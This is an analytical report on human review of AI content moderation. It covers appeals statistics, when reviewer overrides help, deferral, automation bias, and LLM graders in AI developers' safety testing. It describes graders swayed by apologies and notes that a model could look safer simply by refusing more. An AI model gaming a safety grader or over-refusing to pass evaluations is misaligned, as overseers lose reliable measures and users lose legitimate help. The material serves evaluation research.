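People have many reasons not to appeal a wrong decision. Some don't know that they can, and others don't care enough about the post. In the spring of 2020, for instance, 42% of the videos that YouTube removed had never been viewed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). People may also see little point in appealing when a post is timely, since a joke about last night's debate is worth little if it is restored a week later.

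Platforms can also give people an alternative to appealing. Since early 2025, a Meta user who commits a first, less serious violation can avoid a penalty by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people started it in three months, and more than 80% finished. For someone whose post was wrongly removed, the exercise may be quicker and safer than an appeal. But if they choose the exercise, the post stays down and the mistake never appears in the appeal figures.

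Who appeals also depends on location and language. The United States and Canada supplied 33% of the cases submitted to the Oversight Board in 2024, whereas Central and South Asia supplied 7% and sub-Saharan Africa 3%. India has more Facebook users than any other country, so these shares can't reflect where Meta makes its mistakes. Appeals Centre Europe offers its forms in only seven languages, although it accepts content in most languages spoken in the EU. The people with the least access to appeals may well be those whose languages the models and reviewers handle worst, so a low number of reversals in a language doesn't show that moderation in that language is accurate.

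Finally, Meta does not allow appeals where there are "extreme safety concerns", according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. This is reasonable for the worst material, but it means any mistakes in those decisions go uncounted.

### Why appeals miss harmful content that stays up

Appeals are much better at finding wrongful removals than missed violations. When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it usually gets a notice and has a reason to object. When a threat stays up, only someone who saw it, reported it and learned that the platform had done nothing can appeal, and the person it threatens may never have seen it.

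Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows how lopsided appeals can be. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, received 8,288 appeals from users over action against their own posts or accounts and approved 42% of them. It received 153 from people who had reported somebody else, but 144 of these were invalid, mostly because they weren't about a past report. Automattic approved one of the remaining nine, which is not good evidence that it had missed only one violation.

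In 39% of eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe, the complainant wanted content taken down, a far higher share than on Tumblr. Much of the difference is due to organisations that look for posts they want removed and submit them in bulk. The figures on content left up therefore depend heavily on which groups have the staff to do this, and will barely include forms of abuse whose victims have no organisation behind them.

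Random samples also help. Meta uses them to estimate the prevalence of violations, roughly the share of content views that go to violating posts. These estimates capture some of what its systems miss. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits LLMs with closing gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model and the enforcing model overlook the same posts, the estimate will be too low.

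### YouTube's natural experiment

In 2020, YouTube unintentionally tested moderation with much less human review. Faced with a shortage of reviewers after the pandemic sent many home, the company let software remove videos that a person would normally have checked, rather than enforce its rules less, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* gives the appeal figures:

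| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 50% |

The earlier rate was not unusual. YouTube reinstated about 22% of appealed videos in the last quarter of 2019, according to Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020), though Google later revised those figures.

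Appeals roughly kept pace with removals, at about 3 for every 100 videos removed in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. If the appeal rates in the earlier example applied to YouTube, this would mean that wrongful removals rose from about 3% to about 9% of all removals. Those rates are invented, but the change is hard to explain without a real increase in wrongful removals, which YouTube admits happened.

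The increase was partly deliberate. YouTube "accepted a lower level of accuracy" for violent extremism and child safety to catch more violations. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. YouTube therefore took people out of many decisions and, at the same time, let the software remove content on weaker evidence. If it had taken people out but let the software remove only near-certain violations, it would have made fewer wrongful removals and missed more violations.

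YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals and stopped issuing strikes, which count towards penalties on a channel, for most videos removed without human review. With less at stake, people may have appealed only when they had a strong case, which would raise the reversal rate.

Even so, the episode is good evidence that reviewers improved on the classifiers of that period. Normally, YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of videos each quarter that software had flagged. Without that review, many acceptable videos came down, much as crude bots on Reddit removed comments that moderators later restored. YouTube brought human moderators back later that year. According to YouGov's summary of a Financial Times story, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that computers lacked the human ability to understand cultural context and nuance.

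The episode doesn't show whether reviewers would improve on a current LLM. YouTube's systems in 2020 learned from past decisions to spot likely violations, and its reviewers then considered things like whether a video had an educational purpose. An LLM can read the exception for educational videos and try to apply it, though it may do this badly.

Later figures from YouTube are also inconclusive. For one quarter, in data online in early 2025, Google reports 9.5 million removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. YouTube reversed 15% of the removals that were appealed, a lower share than in either quarter of 2020, but people appealed about 5% of removals, compared with 3% before. The reversal rate may have fallen because the software improved or because more people with weak cases appealed.

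Meta's replacement of reviewers with LLMs is a more relevant case. The accuracy of its removals, measured on samples, did not fall as the change began. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct that quarter. In mid-2026, the figures were 91% and 92%. These averages show no surge in wrongful removals like YouTube's, which is weak evidence in the LLMs' favor. But Meta was also trying to remove less content overall, and the averages don't show how the LLMs did on borderline posts.

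### What a reversal shows

People sometimes reverse a model's decision because they judged the post better than the model did, but there are at least three other explanations for a reversal.

When an appeal overturns a decision, the second reviewer may have had more information than the first. Since 2023, Meta has let people explain their posts when they appeal. In February 2024, it received more than 7 million appeals over hateful conduct, and 80% of those appealing added some context. A drag queen, for example, can explain that they used the slur in a clip to describe themself. A model could read the same explanation. If it would also have restored the post, the decision improved because of the added information, not because a human reviewed it.

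A reversal can also simply reflect disagreement between reviewers. Suppose 60% of reviewers would remove a borderline post and 40% would leave it up. If one reviewer removes it and the author appeals, another reviewer picked at random will restore it 40% of the time. Because the author would appeal a removal but not a decision to leave the post up, the chance that it ends up removed falls from 60% to 36%. The appeal process has made the platform more lenient on borderline posts without improving anyone's judgement.

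Platforms may also reverse decisions because it is less trouble than defending them. In 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights, the platform gave the complainant what they wanted before the body ruled. This happened in more than half of cases at one platform and about 2% at another. Some of these platforms surely noticed real mistakes, but they also pay for the procedure, which gives them a reason to end it early. When the Oversight Board selects a case, Meta also has a reason to avoid a long public decision about a post it could quietly restore.

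A second human review does not always help either. Three moderators reviewed a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay. The video broke four of Meta's rules and exposed the men's identities, yet it stayed up until the Oversight Board intervened. A fourth moderator with the same instructions might not have changed the outcome.

#### A test that could separate the explanations

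A platform could use a blinded comparison to measure what its appeal reviewers add. It would have people and a model rejudge a random sample of decisions, including decisions that nobody appealed and decisions to leave posts up. Neither would know the first decision or whether anyone had appealed. In half of the cases, they would see only what the first reviewer saw. In the other half, they would also see the thread, the account's history and a statement from the author, which the platform would have to request if there had been no appeal, and the human reviewers would have more time. A panel of experts with all the information would then decide which answers the rules support, without knowing who gave them.

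The results might look like this, in invented numbers:

| | Original information | More time and context |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 70% correct | 82% correct |
| Model | 71% correct | 81% correct |

In this case, almost all the improvement comes from the extra time and context, and the platform could get most of it by giving the model the author's explanation. If the person's score rose to 82% and the model's stayed at 71%, the case for human appeal reviewers would be strong. If neither score rose, the reversals would mostly be second opinions. The platform should also check how often the person is right when the model is wrong.

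The experts should also be able to answer that the rules support either decision, in which case a reversal counts as neither a correction nor a mistake. The rest of the work is similar to what Meta already does when it samples removals and asks two people to label them. The main changes would be to include posts that stayed up and to have a model judge the posts under the same conditions as the people.

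## When a reviewer improves on a model's decision

A person who can override a model will correct some of its mistakes and overturn some decisions that were right. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. For yes-or-no decisions by a model with error rate *e*, the condition is

*e* × P(override | model wrong) > (1 − *e*) × P(override | model right)

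The left side is the share of all decisions that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from correct to wrong. The reviewer's value depends on whether they can tell the model's wrong decisions from its correct ones.

### Fixing and breaking decisions

Suppose a model decides 1,000 borderline cases, getting 700 right and 300 wrong. Either Ana or Ben then reviews all 1,000 decisions.

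| | Overrides when model is wrong | Overrides when model is right | Fixed | Broken | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 10% | 120 | 70 | 250 |
| Ben | 15% | 10% | 45 | 70 | 325 |

Ana misses most of the model's mistakes but still improves the process. Ben may look more careful because he overrides fewer decisions, but the platform would make fewer mistakes without him.

A useful reviewer can also become harmful when the model improves. Ana's override rates reduce mistakes only while the model is wrong more than 20% of the time. If the platform switched to a model that was wrong 5% of the time and Ana's override rates stayed the same, she would correct 20 wrong decisions and reverse 95 right ones. She would presumably override a better model less often, but only if she knew it was better.

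The comparison can change if a missed violation does, say, four times as much harm as a wrongful removal. If all of Ana's corrections restored harmless posts and all her new mistakes put violations back up, she would prevent 120 units of harm and add 280. If all of Ben's corrections removed violations that the model had missed and all his new mistakes removed harmless posts, he would prevent 180 units and add 70. Ben would then be the better reviewer, even though he introduces more mistakes than he corrects.

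Reviewers also cost money. Let *F* be the average cost of the mistakes a reviewer fixes, *B* the average cost of the ones they introduce and *H* the cost of one review. Review is worth paying for if

*e* × P(override | model wrong) × *F* − (1 − *e*) × P(override | model right) × *B* > *H*

Ana removes a net 50 mistakes per 1,000 reviews, or one for every 20 reviews. If all mistakes are equally serious, her reviews are worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake is worth more than the cost of 20 reviews. That may be true for account bans, but probably not for mild insults.

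### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in performance in Hedges' g, where 1 means one standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23) but better than people alone (g = 0.64). In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as Ana and Ben do.

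Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that gave people an AI with 73% accuracy on each of two tasks. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI's 73% on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

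Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, provided an update on generative AI by having AI agents find and read the studies. The agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), and the combination again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 results because most of the studies never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, there is no sign that combinations have started to beat the better of the two as AI has improved.

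Neither analysis gives override rates, but *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to them. On 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether a model was lying or an AI agent's plan was unsafe, committees of three online raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the raters' would therefore introduce more errors than it corrected.

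But someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 78.0%. The raters' mistakes correlated less with each model's (about 0.41) than Sonnet's mistakes did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). On these questions, people would be a more useful second opinion than another model, if there were a way to tell when to ask them.

### Deferral

Deferral means that a model passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. It usually works like this:

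1. The model makes a decision and gives a confidence score.
2. Software compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is above the threshold, the decision takes effect. If not, the post joins a queue for human review.
4. A reviewer decides, and that decision replaces the model's.

The purpose is to raise *e* in the reviewer's queue. Reviewers who would do more harm than good across all posts may do well on a set where the model is often wrong. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes a version called learning to defer, in which training minimises the sum of the model's losses on the cases it decides and the reviewers' losses on the rest.

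Letting people decide the cases where an AI was least confident improved accuracy in a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked an AI up to 50 times whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was accurate, and used the share of its answers that agreed as its confidence. The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Giving people those sentences removed about 30 mistakes and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

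Deferring to people brought little or no gain in two later studies. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined GPT-5-mini with online participants on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence couldn't be used to find those questions because it was similar whether the model was right or wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and type of human help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of whichever of the person or the model was more accurate.

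A fixed threshold for sending posts to reviewers can also overload a platform's review queue. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) criticises fixed thresholds because the numbers of posts and available reviewers both vary. A threshold that sends reviewers 500 posts on a normal day may send them 1,000 after a terrorist attack, leaving a real threat waiting behind hundreds of borderline jokes. The platform can lower the threshold to shorten the queue, but the model then decides more of the cases that are hard for it.

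### Confident mistakes

Deferral can't correct a mistake that the model makes confidently, because no reviewer sees the post. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), three GPT-4o moderators judged 171 Korean texts for hate speech, and people reviewed only the 28 on which the moderators disagreed. The reviewers, who were not native to Korean culture, got 75% of these right, compared with 43% for GPT-4o alone. But the GPT-4o moderators were unanimous and wrong about another 31 texts, which made up about four-fifths of the system's remaining mistakes.

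The cheap model that Yadav tested has a similar weakness. When it rated a comment about 97% likely to be toxic, only 49% of human raters on average had called the comment toxic. A platform that accepted the model's most confident decisions would remove many comments that half of readers would leave up. Reviewers' decisions also become training data, so if nobody checks a model's confident decisions, it gets no feedback on them.

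#### Other signals

Asking a model narrower questions can help identify comments that people disagree about. Yadav asked the same cheap model separately about insults, threats, obscenity and three other kinds of toxicity, then measured how uncertain the answers were. This uncertainty identified the most divisive comments with a ROC AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the model's ordinary confidence (0.5 is chance). The improvement disappeared on a hate speech dataset from another platform, where the narrower questions scored 0.52.

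On the same hate speech collection, Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had more success with disagreement between copies of one model. They prompted five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano to emphasise different concerns, such as preventing harm, free expression or the law. The system checked whether the copies reached the same decision and how similar their reasons were. If copies give similar reasons but still disagree, they may interpret the post in the same way but weigh its harms differently. The pattern identified the most divisive of 1,000 comments with a ROC AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in the five votes and 0.61 for a single copy's stated confidence.

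Both methods look for posts that people disagree about, which are not necessarily posts the model gets wrong. If reviewers are split 50–50 about a post, sending it to one of them mostly adds randomness to the decision. The methods are more useful for choosing posts that need a panel of reviewers or a clearer policy.

How divisive a comment seems can also be a poor guide to where review saves money. In one of Yadav's calculations, a missed violation costs 5, a wrongful removal 1 and a review 0.5. If half of raters consider a comment toxic, removing it automatically costs 0.5 on average, the same as asking a person. Sending reviewers the comments that seemed most divisive therefore saved no more than sending them random ones. Sending them the comments the model was least sure about did better, but largely by luck. The model overestimated toxicity so much that comments it rated near 50% were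 close to the point where leaving a comment up and removing it cost the same.

#### What deferral costs

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of several ways of choosing which of a model's decisions to send to human reviewers, using a public set of moderation texts from OpenAI. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, the company behind the comparison of models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos. They assumed that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake. GPT-4o-mini got 150 of roughly 900 test items wrong, which would cost $127 without any review. Choosing items for review by simple measures of the model's confidence raised the cost to between $132 and $138. The researchers then trained a second model to predict GPT-4o-mini's mistakes from several signals, including its stated confidence and whether it had called the evidence or the policy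 inconclusive. They report that this cut the cost to $38.

The $38 figure can't be right. At the stated price per review, sending reviewers only the 150 mistakes would cost $81. The published formula subtracts the cost of each avoided mistake twice. According to the study's accuracy scores, the second model sent reviewers 148 items, of which about 105 were mistakes, so the real cost would be about $118. One of the simple confidence measures sent them 339 items, of which about 119 were mistakes, and would cost about $210.

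Combining signals is therefore much better than relying on plain confidence, but here it saves only about 7%. At this price, review saves money only if more than 64% of the items in the queue are mistakes, and when items were selected by plain confidence, only 35% were. The 7% assumes that reviewers fix every mistake they see and never overturn a correct decision. Little of that saving would remain with a reviewer like Ana, and even less with one like Ben. Deferral would be more worthwhile if reviews cost much less than mistakes.

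### Deciding in advance where to trust the model

People can also choose which kinds of post a model may decide, instead of checking its decisions one by one. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 240 crowd workers and a toxicity classifier. The workers searched a set of comments, looked at how the classifier had labelled them and wrote keyword rules for when to trust it. A comment was reported only if it contained one of the keywords and the classifier labelled it toxic. One keyword that worked well on Wikipedia comments was "you". It would be a very poor word filter by itself, but the classifier was good at distinguishing attacks that used "you" from other comments that did.

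The rules made the classifier's reports more precise on both Wikipedia and Reddit comments. On Wikipedia, where the classifier was trained on similar comments, the combination also beat plain keyword filters written by people, but it did not on Reddit, where the classifier was weaker. Explanations of the classifier's decisions didn't help people write better rules, and a list of its most important words may have led some of them to choose bad ones. The study left out violations that fell outside the rules, so it doesn't show whether the method reduces mistakes overall.

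With this approach, a few hours of human work can affect millions of decisions. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some indirect support, since combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That is only a correlation across studies, and nobody in Lai's experiment used an LLM. But a platform could try the approach with a current model, for example by letting it decide spam cases alone and sending people any post whose author might be using a slur about themselves.

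### Automation bias

Automation bias is a person's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It makes a reviewer less likely to override the model's wrong decisions, which is how a reviewer adds value. It also makes the reviewer less likely to override correct decisions, so total accuracy may hardly change even though the reviewer catches fewer mistakes.

Shi and colleagues found this pattern. Some raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, with a short argument for each. Others worked through questions that Gemini had split into parts and mostly filled in. The table gives shares of all questions, and some of these shares are calculated from the published rates.

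| Model and help given | Model alone | Fixed by people | Broken by people | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, no help | 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet, three answers | 65.3% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemini, no help | 63.4% | 13.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini, divided questions | 63.4% | 8.0% | 6.9% | 64.5% |

With Gemini's help, people scored about a point higher than Gemini alone, but this doesn't prove that human oversight was working. They corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's mistakes than people without help did, and scored higher than Gemini because they changed even fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons are observational, so the help may not explain all of the difference. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure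 about. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the suggestions were right, but did not rise significantly where the model was wrong.

Suggestions can also change how people judge ambiguous material. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. Those who saw an LLM's suggested labels often adopted them and generally felt more confident, but they were no faster. Scoring the LLM against these workers' labels raised its measured performance. The same may have happened with AICompanionBench, whose annotator also saw the models' answers.

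Explanations may make reviewers defer to a model more. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw an LLM's explanations agreed more with its labels and with each other. A manager who tracked only inter-rater agreement would have seen an improvement, even if they were all copying the same mistakes.

People don't always defer to the model, however. In a preregistered moderation experiment reported in *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 people judged chatbot conversations from the DICES dataset. They always saw how one demographic group of raters had labelled the conversation, and the correct answer was the majority vote of all raters. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with only these labels and 48.2% when they also saw a prediction from a model trained for the task. The prediction carried a lot of information about the right answer, so people must have ignored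 it or trusted it at the wrong times.

### Remedies for automation bias

#### Showing evidence without a verdict

Guo and colleagues also tried pointing out cues in the conversation that the group's label did not reflect. Accuracy rose to 60.9%, the only clear improvement in the experiment. The system had learned which cues to show from majority votes, so the gain means participants moved closer to the majority, not necessarily that they would apply a platform's rules better.

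Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of helping raters judge sentences their AI was unsure about. The best was showing them search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% they scored without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

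When the human raters were given evidence, the overall accuracy of deferral rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because many raters had probably done the task before. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised raters working without help, and evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing these raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced their accuracy. Professional moderators have far more practice, so they may gain little from evidence, though it might still help them with unfamiliar slang or foreign politics.

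#### Deciding first

A platform can require reviewers to record a decision before they see the model's. This preserves their independent judgement, and comparing their first and final decisions shows how often they abandon a correct one after seeing the model's. Both Jain and colleagues and *Prompting in the Dark* cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this kind of interruption reduces over-reliance. That experiment did not concern harmful content, and Shi and colleagues list deciding first among the ideas that still need testing on safety tasks. The method also takes time because reviewers must judge each post without help, then look again whenever the model's decision differs from theirs.

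#### Planted test cases

A platform can also add posts with known answers to the queue, some with a deliberately wrong verdict from the model. Reviewers then have a reason to stay alert, and the platform can estimate both probabilities in the override condition. The experiments by Jain, Shi, Guo and their colleagues did not test whether adding such posts reduces automation bias.

Schroeder and colleagues' experiment suggests that easy test cases would not be enough, because reviewers can pass them while copying the model on hard cases. To check that people understood the task, the experiment included questions on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand. About 12% of the answers to these were wrong, with no significant difference between people who saw the LLM's suggestions and people who didn't, even though the suggestions had clearly changed the other labels. Useful test cases need a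 verdict that is tempting but that experts agree is wrong. If reviewers override 15 of 100 such verdicts and 10 of 100 correct ones, they are working like Ben, and they will add more mistakes than they fix if the model is wrong less than 40% of the time.

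## Human review in AI developers' safety work

AI developers also pay people to judge borderline content, but most of them never decide what happens to a particular user. Some label examples that developers use to train and test safety classifiers. Others check whether a model that grades other models' answers can recognise harmful answers. A much smaller group reads conversations that software has flagged and can ban the user or start the process of reporting them to the police.

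### Labelling examples

To build a safety classifier, a developer writes a policy, collects examples and has people or another model label each one as allowed or forbidden. The developer then trains the classifier on most of the examples and tests it on the rest. If the labellers mark a murder scene in a thriller as planning for violence, the classifier will learn to flag similar scenes in fiction. The test won't reveal the problem because its labels contain the same mistake.

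People can still label some harmful content much more reliably than small classifiers do. For *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 600 answers from LLMs that had translated, summarised or otherwise worked on harmful texts. They agreed on at least 94% of the answers, based on a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89 on a yes-or-no question, and settled the rest by discussion. Llama Guard 2 and 3 were only about 80% accurate when measured against their labels. However, these classifiers are much weaker than current LLMs, and because the two people agreed so often, few of the answers can have been borderline.

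The choice of examples also limits what researchers can learn from human labels. To collect harmful texts, Chu and colleagues generated 2,500 candidates and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged. Two people checked 400 of these and eventually classed all of them as harmful. The tool therefore seems to raise few false alarms on this material, but because the two people checked only flagged texts, we can't tell how many of the 1,143 texts it didn't flag were harmful.

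According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 clinicians helped the company over several months by writing ideal answers, rating models' answers or giving advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed more than 1,800 answers about serious mental health situations. Their work can change the guides that define a good answer, and so change how the model responds to everyone.

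These clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the figures appear to be raw agreement, some of which would occur by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the answers were bad, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if only a fifth were. Either way, one clinician's label is an unreliable standard for judging a model, and a developer that wants a reliable label for a hard case has to pay several clinicians.

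OpenAI also pays contractors, reportedly hundreds of them, to read real chats (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked documents that people read users' prompts, including sensitive personal information, to improve OpenAI's models. But the project is not specific to harmful content, so the number of contractors doesn't show how many people label borderline cases.

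### Models that grade other models

Before releasing a model, a developer tests it on thousands of difficult prompts. People can't read all the answers every time the model changes, so an LLM grades them. People typically judge a sample, and if the grader agrees with them often enough, it grades the rest alone. The people add value only if their sample exposes the kinds of mistake the grader makes.

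Reported agreement between AI graders and human reviewers varies widely. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), three open models graded answers as harmful or harmless by majority vote. The vote matched human labels about 94% of the time on samples of 100 answers of each kind per language. Agreement was only 62–71% in *Safer or Luckier?*, but the graders there had a harder task. They had to choose the safer of two answers to the same prompt or call a tie, and two answers can both be acceptable. The human raters had also received training and a detailed rubric that the graders lacked, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the models.

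Even a grader that agrees with people 94% of the time may miss a whole type of mistake. *When Safety Speaks a Language* instructed its graders to count any refusal as safe. That makes sense for a study of harmful answers, but a grader with these instructions could never detect a wrongful refusal, such as a chatbot declining to tell a parent which household chemicals are poisonous. A developer that relied on such a grader could make its model look safer by making it refuse more.

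#### Swayed by an apology

A grader can also match human labels without judging harm. Suppose a test contains 100 safe answers and 100 harmful ones, and 80 of the safe answers open with an apology, compared with 10 of the harmful ones. A program that labeled answers safe if they opened with an apology and harmful if they didn't would match the human labels on 170 of the 200 answers, or 85%.

*Safer or Luckier?* tested whether an apology changes how AI models judge an answer's safety. The researchers took answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation, and made a copy of each that was identical except for an opening apology and a claim that the chatbot could not respond. In one example, the apology came before a list of tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. A good grader would have called the two versions equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always preferred the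 apologetic version, and GPT-4o preferred it by a net 83 percentage points. Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

The effect was smaller when the graders compared answers from two different models, as they would in practice. Adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points, and swapping the order in which the grader saw the two answers changed it by up to 29. The larger graders generally agreed more with people but weren't consistently harder to sway, so a high agreement score is a poor guide to how easily a grader is swayed. A panel of three graders with opposing biases did better than single graders but was still swayed.

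All 11 graders date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well be less easily swayed by apologies. The study didn't measure whether apologies also sway people. A developer can easily check its own grader by adding apologies to a few hundred answers and seeing whether the verdicts change. Harmless padding is worth testing the same way, because Chu and colleagues found that mixing harmful material into longer harmless text cut the detection rates of four safety tools by at least 25 percentage points.

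#### Where graders disagree

LLM graders are less reliable on advice than on violence. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs grade answers to 300 questions about topics such as financial advice and automated decisions, and to 56 questions about violence, crime and similar harms. They then translated the questions and answers into five other languages and checked whether each grader's verdicts stayed the same.

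Across languages, the AI graders' safety verdicts had alphas (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.37 to 0.80 for the violent and criminal questions, and 0.09 to 0.58 for the advice questions where alpha could be calculated. Cohere's Command A had the lowest alpha, 0.09, even though its verdicts matched almost 99% of the time. It rated nearly everything safe, so only its few "unsafe" verdicts were informative, and those rarely stayed the same after translation. Google Translate may also have caused some of the changes.

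Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe because it held that an LLM shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other graders mostly accepted it. No human labels were available to show which was right, and labels might not have settled it. The raters who disliked LaMDA's bland advice about relationships and money would probably have sided with Haiku. The developer has to decide whether its chatbot may give such advice and put the decision in the grader's instructions. A financial adviser can then check whether the grader recognises *bad* advice.

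#### Experts and graders at OpenAI

OpenAI's October 2025 post allows a rough comparison between clinicians and automated graders. The graders compared an updated GPT-5 with the August version, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The second column of figures is calculated from the published scores.

| Difficult conversations about | Answers the grader accepted, August → updated | Fall in bad answers, by grader | Fall in bad answers, by clinicians |
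|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

The improvement was much larger by the graders' scores than by the clinicians'. The difference in baseline models doesn't easily explain this gap. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, which seems to have been the worse model, at least in emergencies, so they should have seen the larger improvement.

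The graders may be too lenient towards a model trained to follow the same guides they grade with. But OpenAI also picked conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and if it picked ones that the August model had failed, that model's low scores partly reflect the selection. The post doesn't compare clinicians' and graders' verdicts on the same answers, which would help separate these explanations. Until a developer publishes such a comparison, a grader's score of 92% is weak evidence that a clinician would be satisfied with 92% of the answers.

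### Reviewing flagged conversations

OpenAI finds possible violations with classifiers, reasoning models, lists of forbidden material and user reports, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. In August 2025, it described a "small team" that reviewed conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others. The team could ban accounts, and OpenAI might tell the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police because it considered them too private.

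By April 2026, mental health and behavioural experts were helping OpenAI with difficult cases. Trained reviewers also helped with the alerts it sends to parents of teenagers with linked accounts.

OpenAI did not say in its August post how large the team was or how many conversations it read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. That is plausible given OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people a week for every 100 million users. A small team could not read all of those conversations, so most of these users will get a response only from the model.

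Reviewers also depend on what the software looks for. OpenAI's investigators used to search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Even perceptive investigators could not have helped users whose conversations never reached them.

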